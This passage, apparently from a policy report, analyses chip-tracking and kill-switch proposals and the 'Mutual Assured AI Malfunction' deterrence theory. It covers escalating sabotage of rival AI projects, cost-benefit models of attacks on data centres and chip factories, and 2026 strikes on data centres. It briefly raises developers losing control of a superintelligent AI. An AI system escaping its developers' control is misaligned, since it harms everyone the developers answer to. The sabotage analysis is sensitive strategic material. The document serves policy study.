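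Nvidia denied the allegation, and a few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that a built-in kill switch would be a permanent flaw that hackers could exploit.

The regulator's worry was understandable, because Foster had told Reuters in May 2025 that he wanted rules for tracking chips and for preventing unlicensed ones from starting up (*US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*). But a proposal to add such functions is not evidence that they already exist, as the regulator alleged. Nvidia's denial is also hard to verify, because outsiders cannot examine every circuit and piece of internal software in a chip, and a dormant function would produce no suspicious traffic.

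### Reporting a location and disabling a chip

Much of the dispute comes from confusing location reporting with remote disabling. According to Jacobs, Fleet Intelligence can monitor chips but cannot switch them off. The committee's version of the Chip Security Act does not require remote shutdown. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the draft it examined even prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process.

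Even when location reporting shows that a chip is in China, American officials cannot retrieve it. They can only prosecute the seller or stop supplying the buyer. Disabling the chip would make it worthless to the smuggler's customer. The customer could easily block a remote "off" command by keeping the chip offline, so some engineers suggest licences that expire. The chip would stop, or slow down, unless it regularly received a new licence.

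Mistakes would do far more harm if a location system disabled chips instead of only flagging them. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of 100,000 chips, officials have 100 cases to check. If it disables those 100 chips, the loss of even one can interrupt a training run that uses thousands. A failure of the licensing service could shut down honest customers' chips everywhere, and an attacker who gained control of the service could do the same deliberately.

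## Theory: sabotage of AI projects as deterrence

Some strategists think governments will want to disable a rival's AI computing, and that the threat of this could help keep the peace. The best-known version of this idea appears in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then led Scale AI. They argue that a great power would rather cripple a rival's AI project than let that rival gain decisive superiority, so no country can safely race ahead. They call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

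The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power avoids attacking because the other could still destroy it in return. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, explains that MAIM relies on the threat of stopping a project before its owner can finish it, rather than on revenge after an attack.

### The argument and its premises

The argument begins with superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If only one country had it, that country might develop new weapons much faster than anyone else, and might even find a way to disable its rivals' nuclear forces. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the most likely route is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation builds the next. A lead of a few months could then become insurmountable.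 The developers might also lose control of the resulting AI, which would endanger their allies as well as their rivals.

Even if all this is right, the threat of sabotage works only under four further conditions:

- Rivals can see how far a project has got. Hendrycks and Khoja consider security at most AI companies so lax that well-resourced states can get their information.
- Rivals can stop the project. It needs billions of dollars' worth of chips, in buildings too large and hot to hide easily underground.
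- Rivals can recognise the moment to act. Hendrycks proposes the start of an intelligence recursion.
- Rivals will accept the risk of retaliation, because they fear domination more.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of increasingly severe actions that a worried state could take. It starts with espionage, followed by covert sabotage, such as an insider spoiling a training run. Next come open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the milder actions gives the other side time to back down.

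A state deciding whether to attack faces a choice that can be written as an inequality:

p × H > C + r × R

Here p is the chance that the attack succeeds, H is the harm it would avert, C is the cost of acting, r is the chance of severe retaliation and R is the harm retaliation would do. The numbers below are invented, on a scale where complete domination by a rival is a harm of 100 and a major war is a harm of 200.

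| | Covert attack on one exposed site | Open attack on many sites |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success (p) | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Harm averted (H) | 100 | 100 |
| Cost of acting (C) | 5 | 5 |
| Chance of severe retaliation (r) | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Harm from retaliation (R) | 200 | 200 |
| p × H | 60 | 30 |
| C + r × R | 25 | 45 |
| Better choice | Attack | Hold back |

Poor information can also reverse the result. If the state in the first column is only 40% sure that its rival is close to superintelligence, the expected harm averted falls from 100 to 40. The left side becomes 24, just below 25, so the state should hold back.

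### Seeing progress and choosing the moment

In April 2025 Wildeford and Delaney, two researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argued in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that a state would struggle to know when to act. Unlike a missile launch, which is unmistakable, AI development can advance in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. Spies might watch every step and still misjudge how dangerous the finished system would be. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that even developers cannot reliably predict how well their next model will do a particular task. Jason Ross Arnold makes a related objection in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*.

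Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not governments adopt their proposals. They add that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also think a threat doesn't need a precise threshold. For example, American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the US power grid.

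The power-grid comparison is weak because everyone notices a blackout when it happens, while the share of research that AI does by itself can grow gradually inside one company. Outsiders may disagree for months about whether that share has reached the threshold.

Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand them. MIRI calls this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish something it cannot see, yet needs the threat to gain the right to inspect. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states can begin with ordinary espionage and add agreed checks later, including location verification for chips. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a forum post by Hendrycks, suggests having an AI system inspect a rival's code and report only whether the code complies.

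MIRI would rather set the threshold much earlier, when advanced chips are made or gathered in large data centres. Outsiders can monitor chip factories and data centres far more easily than a model's abilities. But such a threshold would also stop much harmless AI development, and governments would have to agree to it before they had proof of the danger.

### What an attack could achieve

Critics also doubt that sabotage would stop a determined country. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a developer could spread its training across many sites, move it underground or rebuild after an attack. MIRI notes that a developer can return to an earlier saved version of its model if a training run is spoiled. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached.

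Hendrycks and Khoja answer that protecting a project against every kind of attack would take so much time and money that the project would fall behind. They also think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI chips for months or years.

*Can the U.S. and China Deny AI*, which draws on ChinaTalk's 2026 estimates of Chinese computing power, tries to measure the delay that sabotage would cause. Its model forecasts when each country will have enough computing power to train a superintelligent system, allowing for more efficient software. It then removes the chips and factories an attacker destroys and recalculates the date.

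Destroying up to 90% of a country's existing AI computing power causes little delay, because each year's new chips add more computing power than the previous year's. Destroying the few factories that make advanced chips causes a peak delay nearly ten times as long. But this works best years in advance, because a developer close to superintelligence already has most of the chips it needs. Attacking both the factories and the existing chips makes the delay shrink more slowly. Destroying new data centres as they open works best, but the attacker would have to keep bombing for years.

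The defender can also recover by pooling its surviving computing power. In the model, the government takes 90% of it and gives it to the leading developer, which stops serving customers and uses it all for research. This nearly cancels the effect of the combined attack. After a lighter attack on factories alone, the leading developer might have more computing power than before the attack. The overall estimate is a delay of roughly one to five years, and no more than three if the attack comes in the last year before superintelligence.

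These figures depend on uncertain forecasts of chip production and software progress. The model also assumes that the defender keeps building at the planned rate, although investors might refuse to pay for data centres that an enemy is bombing. It covers only physical attacks on computing, not cyberattacks or the loss of key staff.

### Would a country stop racing?

A rival may have good reason to sabotage an AI project even if the threat of sabotage deters no one. Suppose a country values winning the race at 100, would lose 10 if saboteurs ruined its project, and expects them to succeed 60% of the time. Ignoring the risk of war, racing is worth 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 10, or 34, so the country does better by racing than by giving up. Giving up would be the better choice only if the saboteurs succeeded more than 91% of the time.

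Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND make the same point without numbers: a country loses about as much by giving up a project voluntarily as by having it destroyed in an attack, so it has little reason not to try. MIRI concludes that the threat would have to include wider punishment. In the example, the country would give up if it lost more than about 67 from a failed attempt, instead of 10, but threats that large bring both sides much closer to war.

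*The Jackpot Jinx or Why Superintelligence Strategy Is Wrong* claims that MAIM never settles into a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour. There is an equilibrium under the invented numbers, but in it both sides keep racing and sabotaging each other instead of holding back. MIRI reports a similar pattern in war games, where teams playing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects covertly, slowing both without stopping either. The war games are limited evidence because the players risk nothing.

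Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage threats are useful even against a country that keeps racing. The threats would push it towards less dangerous methods and force it to spend money on protection, and if it refused to negotiate, its refusal would be a clear sign of its intentions to rivals. This is a more modest claim than the original one, because the threats would slow the race rather than produce a stalemate.

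### Retaliation and early attacks

Wildeford and Delaney's other main objection is that a nuclear power can deter saboteurs. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM does not depend on identifying the saboteur, or on retaliation, because the saboteur acts first. This does not address the danger that the victim will retaliate. They also call sabotage a proportionate form of self-defence against a bid for total power, and expect other countries to accept this as they come to understand the stakes, though the country under attack may not.

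In the delay model, a state gets the most from an attack several years before superintelligence, when there are fewer targets and destroying chip factories still matters. But it then has the least evidence that an attack is necessary. If it waits for proof, it may be too late, so fear could push it to act on poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that this could happen, and suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might even prefer war. They blame the AI race itself and see agreed warnings and inspections as the remedy.

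In the same model, a Chinese attack is much harder than an American one. China would have to hit more sites, farther away, and destroying Taiwan's factories would cut off many of the chips China buys or smuggles.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates that, if the United States leads, there is a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60% chance that China will then use attacks to delay American development by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States will then back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance of the whole sequence. The chance that attacks cause such a delay, whether or not the United States backs down, is 42% (0.7 × 0.6). These are one researcher's personal judgements, but they imply that sabotage without an American retreat is a serious possibility.

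### Proposals from 2026

Other strategists want to make AI projects harder to damage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a RAND paper by Frelinger and Mueller (2026), proposes making the whole AI industry more resilient so that an attack would achieve less. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by their colleague Mazarr, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks a national AI deterrence strategy tenth in importance. Under that strategy, the United States would threaten sanctions and other penalties against any state that stole model weights or attacked AI infrastructure.

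These proposals conflict with MAIM, which requires each side's projects to remain vulnerable. According to Delaney, a government that wanted MAIM to work would build data centres in remote places, so that an attack killed fewer people, and would not aim for RAND's highest level of security, so that rivals could see what it was doing. But weaker security would also make the weights easier to steal. In the inequality, resilience lowers p for a would-be attacker, and the threat of penalties raises the right-hand side. Both make an attack less attractive, but they also leave the defending country freer to race.

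### Do the 2026 strikes test the theory?

Kutuzov, writing for an investment news site, links the Iranian drone strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres to MAIM and notes that they came almost exactly a year after the paper. The strikes support the premise that rivals can stop a project, since cheap drones closed large sites for months, but those sites ran ordinary cloud services.

Iran's motives were also different, since it said it was hitting sites that served enemy military intelligence. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) lists the Amazon strikes alongside other Iranian attacks on infrastructure, including one on a desalination plant in Kuwait. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* argues that Iran wanted to hurt America's Gulf allies and frighten investors, and that hitting any foreign company's data centre could have had a similar effect.

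The closest link to the theory is Soliman's view, in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (2026), that Iran meant to create doubt about the Emirates' AI projects and failed. Most construction in the Gulf did continue. Even if Soliman is right about the motive, scaring away investors differs from stopping a country that is about to build superintelligence.

The strikes are weak evidence about retaliation, because Iran was already at war with the United States and had less to lose from one more attack. China would face a very different decision about bombing an American data centre in peacetime. The Ukrainian strikes on Yandex came closer to hitting AI development, but they also took place in a war. Weeks later, outsiders still disagreed about whether the supercomputers had survived, and a saboteur with the same uncertainty would not know whether to stop or escalate.

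The strikes do weaken one objection to MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney wrote in 2025 that governments considered missile attacks on data centres unacceptable, but Iran, the United States, Russia and Ukraine have all since attacked them. Such attacks may therefore seem more normal in the next war. Delaney thinks a conflict over Taiwan would make strikes on American AI sites less far-fetched, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a Taiwan crisis more likely to end in war.
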